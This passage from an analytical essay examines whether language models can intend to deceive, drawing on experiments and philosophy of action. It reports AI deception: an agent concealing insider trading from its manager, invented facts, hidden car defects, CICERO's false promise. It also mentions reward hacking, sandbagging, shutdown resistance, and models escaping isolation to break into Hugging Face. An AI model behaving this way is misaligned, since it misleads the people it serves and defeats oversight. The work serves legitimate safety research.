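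When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift almost disappeared. Shkolnikov also sampled an option and left it in the conversation, and the models' later answers matched it about 99% of the time. Their explanations followed the sampled option too, so a model can explain a choice with a reason that did not cause it.

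*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about agents that can see only the public conversation. Suppose both "cat" and "dog" fit everything said so far in a game of Hangman, and the player guesses the letter C. The correct reply depends on the secret word, but the agent sees only the transcript, which is the same in both cases. The theorem holds only if the secret can vary between identical conversations, since a program that always chose "cat" after a given opening would play consistently without any memory.

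Baldelli and colleagues also show that a private memory, carried over from one turn to the next, restores consistency. This limits how far the findings from the guessing game generalise. An agent with private notes could form a plan to deceive long before anyone asked about it. A researcher who could read those notes wouldn't have to rely on what the agent said afterwards.

### False answers the model did not favour

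To study selection, Shkolnikov gave the models a twenty-line equipment log and asked counting questions, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. The sampling rule left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, even though the models often scored the true answer higher. Shkolnikov then had an external random selector, instead of the models, choose between "Yes" and "No", and it chose the false answer about 53% of the time.

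A single false answer is therefore weak evidence of which answer the model scored highest. But checking only the highest-scoring answer can miss deception. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of lying when its listener could be fooled and a 5% chance when the listener already knows the truth. The truth scores highest in both cases, so every lie could be attributed to sampling, yet a lie is six times as likely when the listener could be fooled. The causal definitions apply to a system's policy, which here includes the sampling, and this policy clearly responds to whether a lie would work. Comparing the rates of lying under different conditions would detect this response without labelling the coin-flipping system deceptive.

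### Whether it matters that someone can be misled

For the experiments on utility, Shkolnikov rebuilt a well-known 2023 test in which GPT-4 played a trading system called Alpha. In the new version, Alpha has received a confidential tip about a merger and traded on it. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether it received non-public information before the announcement. The prompt stated in some runs that Amy knew only what Alpha reported about the origin of the trade, and in others that she had already seen the tip. The table shows how much Amy's ignorance increased the models' preference for concealing the tip when the answer did not affect profits.

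| Wording of the question | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" admits the tip | 59 points | 25 points |
| "No" admits the tip | 8 points | 1 point |
| Average | 33 points | 13 points |

This is good evidence that the possibility of misleading Amy affected the answers, at least under the first wording. The effect nearly disappears for Qwen under the second, so the averages describe neither wording well. A follow-up experiment was meant to test whether the effect depended on what the models expected Amy to conclude. Its first run failed checks on whether the models had registered the facts in the prompt, and a revised version was inconclusive.

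The counterfactual definitions already rule out utility misattribution, because under them an agent intends an outcome only if the outcome gave it a reason to act. The experiment with Amy is close to a test of behavioural intention, which checks whether an agent's policy changes when an outcome is guaranteed. But the experiment makes the outcome impossible instead of guaranteeing it, since no report can keep Amy ignorant of a tip she has already seen. To guarantee the outcome, the prompt would have to state that Amy will go on believing the trade was based on public analysis, whatever Alpha reports.

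The two versions can give different results if the system is penalized for being caught. Suppose it gains nothing from Amy's ignorance, but has a slight preference for answering "No", worth 1, and loses 2 if she catches it lying. When Amy knows nothing, it denies the tip, because "No" is worth 1 and "Yes" is worth 0. When she has already seen the tip, it admits it, because "No" is then worth −1. This change wrongly suggests that the system denied the tip to keep her ignorant. If her false belief were guaranteed, "No" would still be worth 1 and the system would still deny the tip, which shows that misleading her was not its reason.

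The experiment also shows a gap in the definition of behavioural intention. Because any change of policy counts, Qwen's shift of one point would satisfy the definition as fully as Gemma's shift of 59. Anyone applying it to a model that answers with probabilities has to decide how large a change is enough.

Shkolnikov got less clear results from changing Alpha's objective. Under the first wording, telling Alpha to maximise quarterly returns increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. An agent that understood the rules and cared about returns should have become more honest when concealment forfeited the gains. But the models fell short on checks of their understanding of the payoffs, so they may have been pursuing returns with a mistaken view of how to get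 them.

### A disputed measure of deceptive intention

Most tests of this kind give the model a reason to deceive. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) instead looked for deception on ordinary logic questions. They listed who can contact whom, then asked whether one person can reach another through a chain of contacts. The answer is yes for "linked" questions, where the chain is complete, and no for "broken" questions, where one link is missing.

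Their *deceptive intention score* compares a model's accuracy on the two types:

ρ = ½ log [(L / B) × (L′ / B′)]

L and B are the probabilities of answering linked and broken questions correctly. L′ and B′ are the same probabilities for questions about whether one person *cannot* reach the other. Using both wordings cancels out any general preference for the word "Yes". A positive score means the model tends to report links that don't exist, and a negative score means it tends to miss real ones. A model that is right on 90% of linked questions and 60% of broken ones, under both wordings, scores log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41.

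A second measure, the *deceptive behaviour score*, uses a follow-up to each broken question, about a stretch of the chain half as long with the same missing link. The score is the probability that a model gets the long question wrong and the short one right, again averaged over the two wordings. Wu and colleagues treat the answer to the short question as the model's belief, because research on people suggests that they are more likely to answer easy questions truthfully.

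They tested 16 models on chains of up to 80 people. For most models, both scores rose as the chains got longer, and models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. OpenAI's o3-mini tended to overlook links, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to invent them, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored close to zero on both measures. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither score is enough by itself to show deception, because a systematic mistake could raise the first and difficulty with long questions could raise the second. But they consider high scores on both strong evidence of deception.

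Shkolnikov objects that the short answer shows only what the model favours after seeing an easier question, not what it believed when it answered the harder one. Uneven errors could come from how a model represents chains or from the limits of its ability. Nobody has shown that misleading the user about these chains would benefit the model.

The objection is right, and a simple program shows why combining the scores doesn't help. Suppose the program can follow up to 25 links, and on longer chains it guesses, saying 90% of the time that the chain is complete. On chains of 40 people, it gets 90% of linked questions right and 10% of broken ones, which gives an intention score of log 9 = 2.2. It answers every 20-link follow-up correctly, so its behaviour score is 0.9. Both scores are high, and both rise once the chains exceed the program's limit, though it was not trying to mislead anyone. A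 more capable program would show the same pattern at greater lengths, which is roughly what Wu and colleagues found with stronger models.

The grading rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) are more cautious. They exclude miscalculations and unsupported inferences unless there is evidence that the model deliberately misled someone. Under these rules, a contradiction is not sufficient evidence.

One of Wu and colleagues' additional tests offers a better starting point. When the user said they strongly suspected that a path existed, the two models tested moved towards inventing one. Here the model might gain the user's approval by inventing a path. A researcher could tell it that either answer will please the user equally, and see whether it stops inventing links.

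### The sentence where reasoning turns

Even if a model deceives someone for a reason, the final output doesn't show when it decided to. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, look for that moment in the model's written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, let the model finish it 50 times, and count how many of the completions are deceptive. If 10 of 50 are deceptive before a sentence is included and 40 of 50 are afterwards, that sentence raises the rate from 20% to 80%. They call any rise of more than 30 percentage points a *deceptive commitment juncture*.

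They used five settings in which deception could pay but no prompt asked for it:

- a card game in which players can lie about their cards;
- a maze, with a guide who earns money for each instruction;
- investment advice from an adviser on commission;
- a used-car sale in which the seller knows about hidden defects;
- a salary negotiation in which the candidate can invent a rival offer.

The share of deceptive reasoning traces with such a juncture ranged from 16% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58% for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. On average, the first juncture came between 57% and 67% of the way through the trace. A majority of human judges predicted deception in 26% of cases when the traces stopped just before the juncture, and in 79% when they included the juncture sentence.

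Merrill and Srivastava kept only situations from which the same model had produced both an honest and a deceptive trace, so sampling helped decide which one it produced. As in the guessing game, a choice made through sampling can start to guide later text once it is written down. This explains how a model becomes committed to a choice but not why, since a model that wrote "heads, so I'll hide the rust" after an imaginary coin toss could also have a very sharp juncture. The labels don't establish a motive either. In the maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, so, as Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge, a guide who is bad at mazes would also be labeled deceptive.

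They also intervened on the models' attention heads, components that control how a model draws on earlier text. They used the card game to select fewer than 10% of the heads, then replaced the activity of those heads with activity from honest continuations. This made the deceptive sentence 45% to 75% less likely in the card game and 31% to 77% less likely in the other settings. Two coins could not produce a mechanism shared across such different settings, though the mechanism might be for pursuing payment or following a role rather than for misleading people.

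Guaranteeing the outcome could help to tell these explanations apart. A researcher could cut off the car seller's reasoning just before it decides whether to disclose the defects, add that the buyer has already signed the contract and can't withdraw, and resample. If the seller then disclosed the defects, that would suggest it had been hiding them to make the sale.

### What the model believes

Deception also requires a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share, and establishing what a language model believes can be difficult. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, begin with examples from animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines to go out, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent thinks. One way to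 distinguish the dog from the poker player is to see whether the behaviour changes when the target is visibly sceptical. Smith and colleagues suggest similar experiments for AI systems, but these require some idea of what the system believes in each condition.

They describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us predict the third. An animal usually wants food, safety or a mate, so we can infer its beliefs from its behaviour. With a language model, we may know neither its beliefs nor its desires. A chatbot's actions are also mostly statements. We can catch a person doing something that contradicts what they say, but when a model outputs two contradictory statements, it isn't obvious which one expresses its belief.

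The prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to abandon the claim. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. "I am Qwen" could therefore be sincere in the first case and role-play in the second, but a researcher who assumed that Gemini's belief stayed the same would call both lies.

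In another test, a user told the model to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter and said the correct answer would help them build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 often chose a wrong answer, and when it did, it frequently went on to explain that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong answers alone look like deception to prevent harm, but a model that wanted the user to believe them would hardly have explained what it was doing.

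Researchers sometimes try to avoid these problems by training models to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it or might say it by reflex. They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning stated the hidden belief. One, trained to believe that its user was a woman, translated the user's English into French with feminine word endings. When asked, it denied having any information about the user's gender.

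This example fits the definition of belief as acceptance, because the model acts as though the user is a woman and would presumably choose different endings if it knew otherwise. But Cooney and colleagues point out that the method is somewhat circular. Verifying a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can include only models whose beliefs they can already detect in some setting.

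A gap between what a model represents and what it says isn't necessarily deceptive either. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used models' internal activity to estimate their beliefs about hidden information in games, such as an opponent's cards. In most tests, these estimates were more accurate than the beliefs the models stated. The models may have failed to use all the information they had.

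### Following instructions and playing a part

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such anecdotes without establishing how often apt combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace analysed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see.

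Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in AI research, including a reliance on striking examples and a lack of control conditions. In one widely cited anecdote, GPT-4 is said to have decided to hire a worker online and deceive them into solving a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested the hiring site and browsed the web for the model. One study reported that language models often cheated when playing against a strong chess program, but its definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. In another study, researchers told models to underperform and they did, which is also what one would expect from models that follow instructions.

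They also suggest changing the cover story. A model that receives conflicting instructions to finish a task and to shut down may alternate between them, and a report may describe this as resisting shutdown. If a model alternated in the same way between two desserts it had been told to recommend, nobody would be alarmed. The comparison can show only that conflicting instructions are enough to produce the behaviour, not that the shutdown case is harmless.

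Their criticisms apply best to studies that report only how often a behaviour occurred. The experiment with Amy has a control condition, and so does the work by Højmark and colleagues, who taught copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewarded. Attributing a motive to a model is easier to justify when a specific change in what the model has been told changes its behaviour as would be expected if it had that motive.

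### Where the objective came from

Shkolnikov's last experiment examines where a deceptive strategy comes from. The first prompt gave the model only the role of Alpha. The second added the objective of preserving the trade's gains and a rule that disclosing the tip would forfeit them. The third added the tactic of telling Amy that the trade came from public analysis. The third prompt increased the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen compared with the second.

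When the models reasoned first, most stated their answer before the measurement. After Shkolnikov cut the reasoning short to remove these statements, the differences were 36 and 29 points. It isn't surprising that spelling out a tactic made a difference, and Shkolnikov doesn't conclude that models can't devise one. Even concealment under the first prompt might reproduce something from the training data.

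Shkolnikov uses "agency" only for behaviour driven by the system's own objective, and argues that no existing experiment on deception has demonstrated it. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their intended isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shkolnikov considers this strong evidence of capability and of a control risk, but not of malicious agency, because the prompt supplied the objective and the surrounding software kept the models running.

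On one view, an objective is no less the system's own because a prompt or training supplied it. The causal definitions refer to an agent's utilities and policy, not to where they came from. A hired gunman intends to kill even though his client chose the victim, and Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows for an objective that somebody else provided. A system can also choose its own means to an assigned end. If the models in the July incident would have left Hugging Face alone had they already had what they were trying to get from it, they intended to break in, even if someone else set the task.

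It is also unclear what could meet Shkolnikov's standard for ownership. Shkolnikov says that persistent internal state and biological objectives can organise the behaviour of even bacteria and Venus flytraps. Natural selection gave them those objectives, much as training gives a network its weights, and those weights persist from one conversation to the next. If an objective that comes from outside a system doesn't count as the system's own, then the flytrap's objectives shouldn't count either.

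The opposing view is that the source of a misleading strategy shows whose intention we are observing. Someone who reads out a misleading script may deceive the audience, but the script's author devised the strategy. Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster is little evidence of how the actor behaves offstage. A model playing Alpha may be trying to continue a story convincingly. Amy doesn't exist, and the researcher reading the answer knows about the tip, so nobody acquires the false belief that deception requires.

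Shkolnikov tried to separate the models from the role they were playing by telling them that Alpha's gains were fictional and that they would receive their own score. Their own score affected concealment by about 6 points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen, compared with 1 and 3 for Alpha's gains. But the prompt supplied both objectives, and the stakes weren't comparable, so the result doesn't show that either objective was the model's own.

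The first view is more convincing about intent in general, because almost any goal has a source outside the agent. But role-play can change which outcome the model is acting to bring about, and then the source of the objective does affect intent. If Amy were guaranteed to stay ignorant whatever the model did, a model that hides the tip to keep a story believable might still hide it, but one that hides it to keep her ignorant would no longer have that reason.

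The source of the behaviour also affects how far it is likely to spread. An objective that exists only in a prompt disappears when the prompt is removed. But Cooney and colleagues used written instructions to produce hidden behaviour in their models, then trained the models on the results without those instructions. The behaviour continued in conversations that never mentioned it.

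## Whether intent requires awareness or the ability to report it

A system could act on an objective without knowing that it has one. If Cooney and colleagues' model was sincere when it denied having any information about its user's gender, it didn't know it was hiding anything, and many people would hesitate to say that it meant to deceive. Awareness also matters in English law, where a jury must ask whether a defendant appreciated a risk. The causal definitions don't require an agent to know what it is doing or why. Anscombe, by contrast, held that an agent acting intentionally always knows what it is doing.

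### Anscombe's condition

Anscombe identified intentional actions by a special sense of the question "Why?", which asks for the agent's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with her example of a man working a pump. When asked why he is moving his arms, he says he is operating a pump. When asked why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water, and when asked again, he says he is poisoning the people in the house. Each answer gives another description under which he acts intentionally. But if someone asks why he is pumping water and he replies "I was not aware I was doing that", he rejects the question, and he isn't pumping water intentionally.

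She also thought that people know their own intentional actions without observing them. You have to look at a blackboard to learn what someone else is writing on it, but not to learn what you are writing yourself. Philosophers dispute what this knowledge involves, though they widely agree that it doesn't rest on inference.

People usually reply "I was not aware" when they had no awareness at all of what they were doing, so the reply doesn't show that intent requires anything as strong as knowledge. Also, asking a man why he is pumping water tells him that he is pumping water. This is a particular problem with language models, because asking "Why did you mislead the customer?" puts into the prompt information that the model should already have.

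A better argument begins with actions that take time. A woman who is writing a letter and stops to cook a snack is still writing the letter, in a broad sense, because she represents herself as writing it and that representation guides what she does next. If the representation is true, and not by accident, it is close to knowledge. This argument makes it plausible that intentional action needs a guiding representation, but it doesn't show that the agent must experience that representation or be able to describe it.

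### Davidson's carbon copies

Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard on a page, trying to make ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know that he is succeeding, or even believe it with any confidence. Davidson says that if the man is making ten copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally.

Under the causal definitions, he can also intend the copies, just as a doctor can intend a cure when the operation will probably fail. If we guaranteed the copies in exactly the settings where pressing hard would produce them, he would no longer have a reason to press hard.

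Michael Thompson replied on Anscombe's behalf that people normally get more than one try. If the first attempt produces only five copies, the man can make five more, and he knows throughout that he is making ten copies. Someone can likewise know that she is crossing a street, even if a car stops her halfway. Thompson compares succeeding with only one try to winning a lottery, and Will Small compares the man in that case to an untrained runner attempting a four-minute mile. On this view, a man with only one try doesn't know that he is making ten copies, but he isn't making them intentionally either.

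Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, answer with a case that depends less on luck. In 2003, the baseball player Albert Pujols batted .359, compared with .263 for the average player. He got those hits through skill, so it is natural to say he got many of them intentionally. But he couldn't have known during a swing that he was getting a hit, since he failed nearly two times in three. They add everyday examples, such as cracking an egg without spilling any on the counter.

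This seems a good reason to reject the full knowledge condition, though Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, defends Anscombe against a further objection, that while someone is still acting there is no fact yet about whether they will succeed. Davidson accepted a weaker condition, under which an agent must know what he is doing under at least one description that makes the action intentional. The copier meets this condition because he knows that he is writing, even though he may not know that he is making ten copies. Others require only belief, or say that agents normally know what they are doing. A system with no awareness of its actions would fail both Anscombe's condition and Davidson's.

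### Where the causal definitions are silent

Under the 2018 definitions, an agent needs alternatives, probabilities and utilities to have intent. The expected utility V(a) is the same whether or not the agent deliberated over these numbers, felt a desire or could tell anyone about them.

Subjective intention comes closest to Anscombe's condition, because it depends on the agent's own causal model. If the man at the pump doesn't represent any connection between his arms and the water, he can't intend to pump water. But the definition requires only that this representation help determine his choice. He doesn't have to be able to use it for anything else, such as answering a question about what he is doing.

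Behavioural intention doesn't require the agent to have beliefs, and the definition of deception in causal games replaces belief with acceptance. Compagno and Zennaro list "state-awareness" among the features that a model of an agent should represent, but in their equations this means only that what the agent does depends on what would have happened otherwise, a condition that a thermostat can meet.

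A follower of Anscombe could object that the agent's own understanding should determine the descriptions under which an action is intentional, whereas in a causal model the modeller determines them by choosing the variables. An agent in the loop-track case could therefore count as intending to kill the man in one model and only to hit him in another. This is a good objection and a reason to find out how the agent itself represents the situation. But an agent could distinguish the hit from the death when choosing without being conscious of the distinction or able to report it.

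### Experience, access and report

The claim that intent requires awareness could mean that the agent must consciously experience its intention, be able to use its reason for acting when reasoning further, or be able to report that reason accurately. These requirements have different observable consequences.

*Conscious experience* does not by itself change the result of any causal test. If two systems would choose the same policy under every intervention, they have the same behavioural intentions, even if only one of them feels anything. To observe a difference between them, we would need a theory of which physical or functional features go with experience. One candidate, global workspace theory, links conscious access in people to a limited set of representations that the brain makes widely available for reasoning and speech.

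In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic described something similar in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), they identified the concepts a model is ready to put into words by measuring how its internal activity affects later output across many contexts. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache see several close similarities to the human workspace. This is some evidence about consciousness for anyone who accepts global workspace theory, but someone who rejects the theory can accept all the measurements and still doubt that the model experiences anything.

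*Access* should matter when an agent learns something new. Suppose Bob discovers that his insurance policy also covers floods and that flooding the garage would be cheaper than burning it. If he can reason from his desire for the payout, he will consider turning on the taps. A system that had only learned to light fires when insured would keep lighting them. Behavioural intention requires the agent's policy to change when the outcome is guaranteed, but it doesn't require this ability to find new means. Ward and colleagues' assumption of robust optimality does require something similar, since an agent that responds optimally to every intervention must exploit any new route to its goal that an intervention creates.

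*Accurate report* is the easiest to test, because a researcher can change something that affects the system's choice and then ask the system why it made that choice. People don't usually treat accurate report as necessary for intent. For example, a man may have meant a cutting remark to humiliate someone even if he sincerely denies it.

### Comparing stated reasons with known causes

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave small language models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with and without an added sentence that attributed a particular wrong answer to an expert. After a model answered, Eftekharizadeh used a separate prompt to ask why it had chosen that option. The table shows how much the added sentence increased choices of that wrong answer, and how often the explanations mentioned the expert's view.

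| Model | Increase in choosing the named answer | Explanations mentioning the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

Eftekharizadeh read every explanation that the keyword search had flagged and checked the rest for missed mentions, finding only eight in 8,464 explanations, too few to explain the low rates. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 16.7% of cases where it resisted the suggestion, but in only 3.1% of cases where it followed the suggestion. These are short explanations from small models, so larger models could well do better.

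When an explanation leaves out the expert, the model may have made up a plausible story from the question and its answer, or it may have used the information about the expert without putting it into words. Eftekharizadeh tried to tell these apart by changing the models' internal activity. In one test, copying activity from the original answer into the explanation stage shifted the model's output by 0.194 on the scale used, compared with 0.189 for activity from a run in which the expert had named a different option. Almost any copied activity seemed to have the same effect, so the test gave no evidence that the explanation drew on what the expert had said.

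Two other methods failed their controls in the three main models. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the changes being compared differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that nobody has established that the explanations draw on the cause of the answer.

Models can report their reasons much better when researchers have trained those reasons into them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters with random preferences, such as how much Macbeth cares about ceiling height when buying a flat. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the preferences. In separate conversations, they then asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature.

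The reported weights correlated with the weights the models used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For versions without this training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense doesn't explain the result. When the researchers also trained the models to report the weights of half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75, and the models' reports of preferences they already had improved too. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught them to describe Macbeth correctly.

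*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) used a test closer to the causal definitions. The researchers asked models how to edit a text so that their own answer about it would change, then made the edit and ran the model again. Larger models proposed edits that worked more often, and the correlation between size and success was 0.87. A researcher could similarly ask a model whether it would still have misled someone if the outcome had been guaranteed, then test its answer experimentally.

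A model's fluency in explaining itself is a poor sign of accuracy. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers told six leading models the right answer after each session and asked them to explain their reasoning. The models blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions, but the model that described its bias most fluently also showed the most bias in its judgments.

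*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead had models review their own reasoning afterwards, in a new session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a clearly illogical step in all 13 answers where people had confirmed one. The researchers took such results to suggest that the strongest models know when they are being illogical. But Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 answers, and recognising a mistake on review doesn't show that it noticed the mistake while making it.

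### Detecting internal states

Other experiments test self-knowledge by altering a model's internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activity when a prompt mentioned a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the model's average activity for other words. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activity in a new conversation and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model succeeded only if it answered yes before mentioning the word and then identified the word.

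Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best settings. None of the production models falsely claimed to detect an injection across 100 trials without one. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain its successes.

Such a bias does explain some results with other models. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that it fully accounted for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's apparent success on yes/no questions. The same model could still identify which of ten sentences had received an injection with up to 88% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance, but only when the injection was in its early layers.

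A model can also carry information that it doesn't report. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), an earlier injection changed the probabilities of an open-weight Qwen model's answers, but "no" remained the most likely answer with or without the injection. Better prompts greatly improved the model's reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that suppressing a model's tendency to refuse requests improved detection by 53% without meaningfully increasing false alarms.

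Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found separate components for detecting a change in a model's activity and for locating it. They altered the activity at one of ten positions and asked the model to name the position or say "none". Three models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average. One group of attention heads influenced whether the model reported any position, and another helped select which one. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal activity, the model tended to answer "none" even though the second group still carried information about the location.

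The evidence is less clear for models' ordinary states. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged self-access mixed. One study suggested that a model could predict its own behaviour using information an outside observer lacks. Another found that models' judgments of grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

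Even detecting an injection may involve less than it appears to. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes an argument by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald that Lindsey's results show that models notice that something has changed but don't have direct access to what has changed.

Lindsey's experiment on intended outputs bears most directly on intent. Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence unrelated to bread, but forced its answer to be "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally said it was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread before the forced answer, the model tended to say the answer was intentional and make up a reason for it. Injecting the concept afterwards didn't have this effect.

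The model never chose to say "bread", so under the 2018 definitions it didn't intend to say it. Its report depended on a real internal state that would normally come before saying the word, but that state played no part in producing this answer. Even a correct report would cover only what the model had planned to say, while intent in the causal sense also concerns what it planned to achieve by saying it.

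### Reports as evidence and as a requirement

Given these results, a denial is much weaker evidence than an admission. Suppose Lindsey's injections occur in half of all trials, and treat each of Opus 4.1's failures as a denial. A denial then lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 1) = 44%. An admission raises it to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.03) = 87%, even if we assume a false-alarm rate of 3%, which zero errors in 100 trials can't rule out.

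These figures apply to injected concepts, and reports of motives may be less reliable. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, Qwen3-8B failed to mention the expert more often when it followed the expert's suggestion (97% of cases) than when it resisted (83%). As the guessing-game experiments showed, a model can also explain a choice it had not made before the question came up.

If intent required accurate report, teaching Plunkett and colleagues' models to describe their preferences would have given them new intentions, even if they went on making the same choices. Resetting Zou and colleagues' first group of heads could likewise remove a model's intention just by stopping the model from reporting it. Both consequences are hard to accept, because intent is supposed to explain what an agent does, and in neither case has that explanation changed.

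We learn less about access from these experiments. A model that leaves the expert out of its explanation may still be able to use what the expert said in further reasoning, and one that names an injected word may be unable to do anything else with it. To test access, researchers would have to give the model a new problem that it could solve only by drawing on its reason for the earlier choice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a way to turn internal activity into text, which lets researchers examine what a model represents without relying on what it says about itself. They could use this method to check whether the reason was present, but they would need other evidence to show that it guided the choice.

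### A false answer and a sincere denial

Suppose a guest asks a booking system whether a hotel is quiet. The system's records show building work next door, but it answers "Yes" in a single step, without any written reasoning, and the guest books. A booking adds 10 to the system's utility and a false answer subtracts 1, so "Yes" has a utility of 9. "No" would lose the booking and has a utility of 0.

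The hotel's manager later asks whether the system misled the guest to get the booking, and it says no. The system gains nothing from what the manager believes and would give the same answer if the manager already knew the truth. The denial is sincere in the sense that it isn't meant to mislead the manager.

The system might have produced its first answer by anticipating what the guest would believe and do. Or it might have learned in training to say "Yes" to any question about a hotel's good points, without representing the guest.

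If we guarantee that the guest will think the hotel is quiet whatever the system says, the guest will book either way. Saying "No" then earns 10, while saying "Yes" still earns 9. A system that anticipates the guest's reaction will switch to "No", but one that says "Yes" only out of habit will keep saying it. If we retrain the second system with the guarantee in place, it will also learn to say "No", because that earns more.

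| Definition | System that anticipates the guest's belief | System with only a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) | Intends the false belief | No beliefs or utilities of its own to assess |
| Subjective intention | Intends the false belief | No beliefs or utilities of its own to assess |
| Behavioural intention, changing only the prompt | Intends the false belief | Does not intend it |
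| Behavioural intention, with retraining | Intends the false belief | Intends it, if we count the training process as part of the agent |
| Deception in causal games | Deceives the guest | Deceives the guest, if its training reward counts as its utility |
| Oblique intent to spoil the guest's stay | Only if it predicts this as nearly certain | No, because it makes no prediction |
| Anscombe's condition | Does not mislead intentionally | Does not mislead intentionally |

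The denial affects only the last row. In either case, the system counts as deceiving the guest. It would say "Yes" whether or not the hotel was quiet, so by the acceptance test it doesn't believe its own answer. It doesn't deceive the manager, because misleading the manager wasn't a reason for its answer.

Anscombe's condition implies that the system that anticipates the guest's belief doesn't intend to mislead them, which seems too generous. That system is like the man with the cutting remark, whose words we can explain only by the effect he was after. It seems more natural to say that the system with a habit lacks this intent, but its lack of awareness isn't the best explanation. Nothing in the trained network responds to whether the guest is misled, and that would still be true if the network had learned to say, correctly, that training had rewarded it for saying "Yes".

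Making the system write out its reasoning would not necessarily reveal which kind it is. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when forced to answer at once, and more often when they reasoned first. The researchers then cut each reasoning trace off before it stated a decision and asked another model to predict the decision. The predictions were about 97% accurate for traces that ended in honesty, but only about 53% accurate for those that ended in deception, where guessing would give 50%. A more informative test of the booking system would be to state in the prompt that the guest has already paid and can't cancel, and see whether the system still says the hotel is quiet.

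## Whether safety needs a notion of intent

The guest who booked the noisy hotel loses the same amount of sleep whether the booking system anticipated the guest's false belief or only tended to answer "Yes". To someone trying to prevent such harm, measuring how a system's outputs affect people and ignoring intent may seem simpler.

### Judging effects alone

Park, Goldstein and colleagues took this approach in *AI Deception* (2023). They defined deception as systematically causing others to have false beliefs in order to achieve something other than telling the truth. A system can meet this definition without literally having beliefs or goals. They argued that the risk depends on whether the system regularly does things that we would call deceptive if a person did them.

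One of their examples is CICERO, a system Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game about alliances and conquest. Meta trained it to be largely honest, and its developers said it would never intentionally backstab an ally. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England there, and once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. It is debatable whether CICERO intended anything, but its false promise left England exposed either way.

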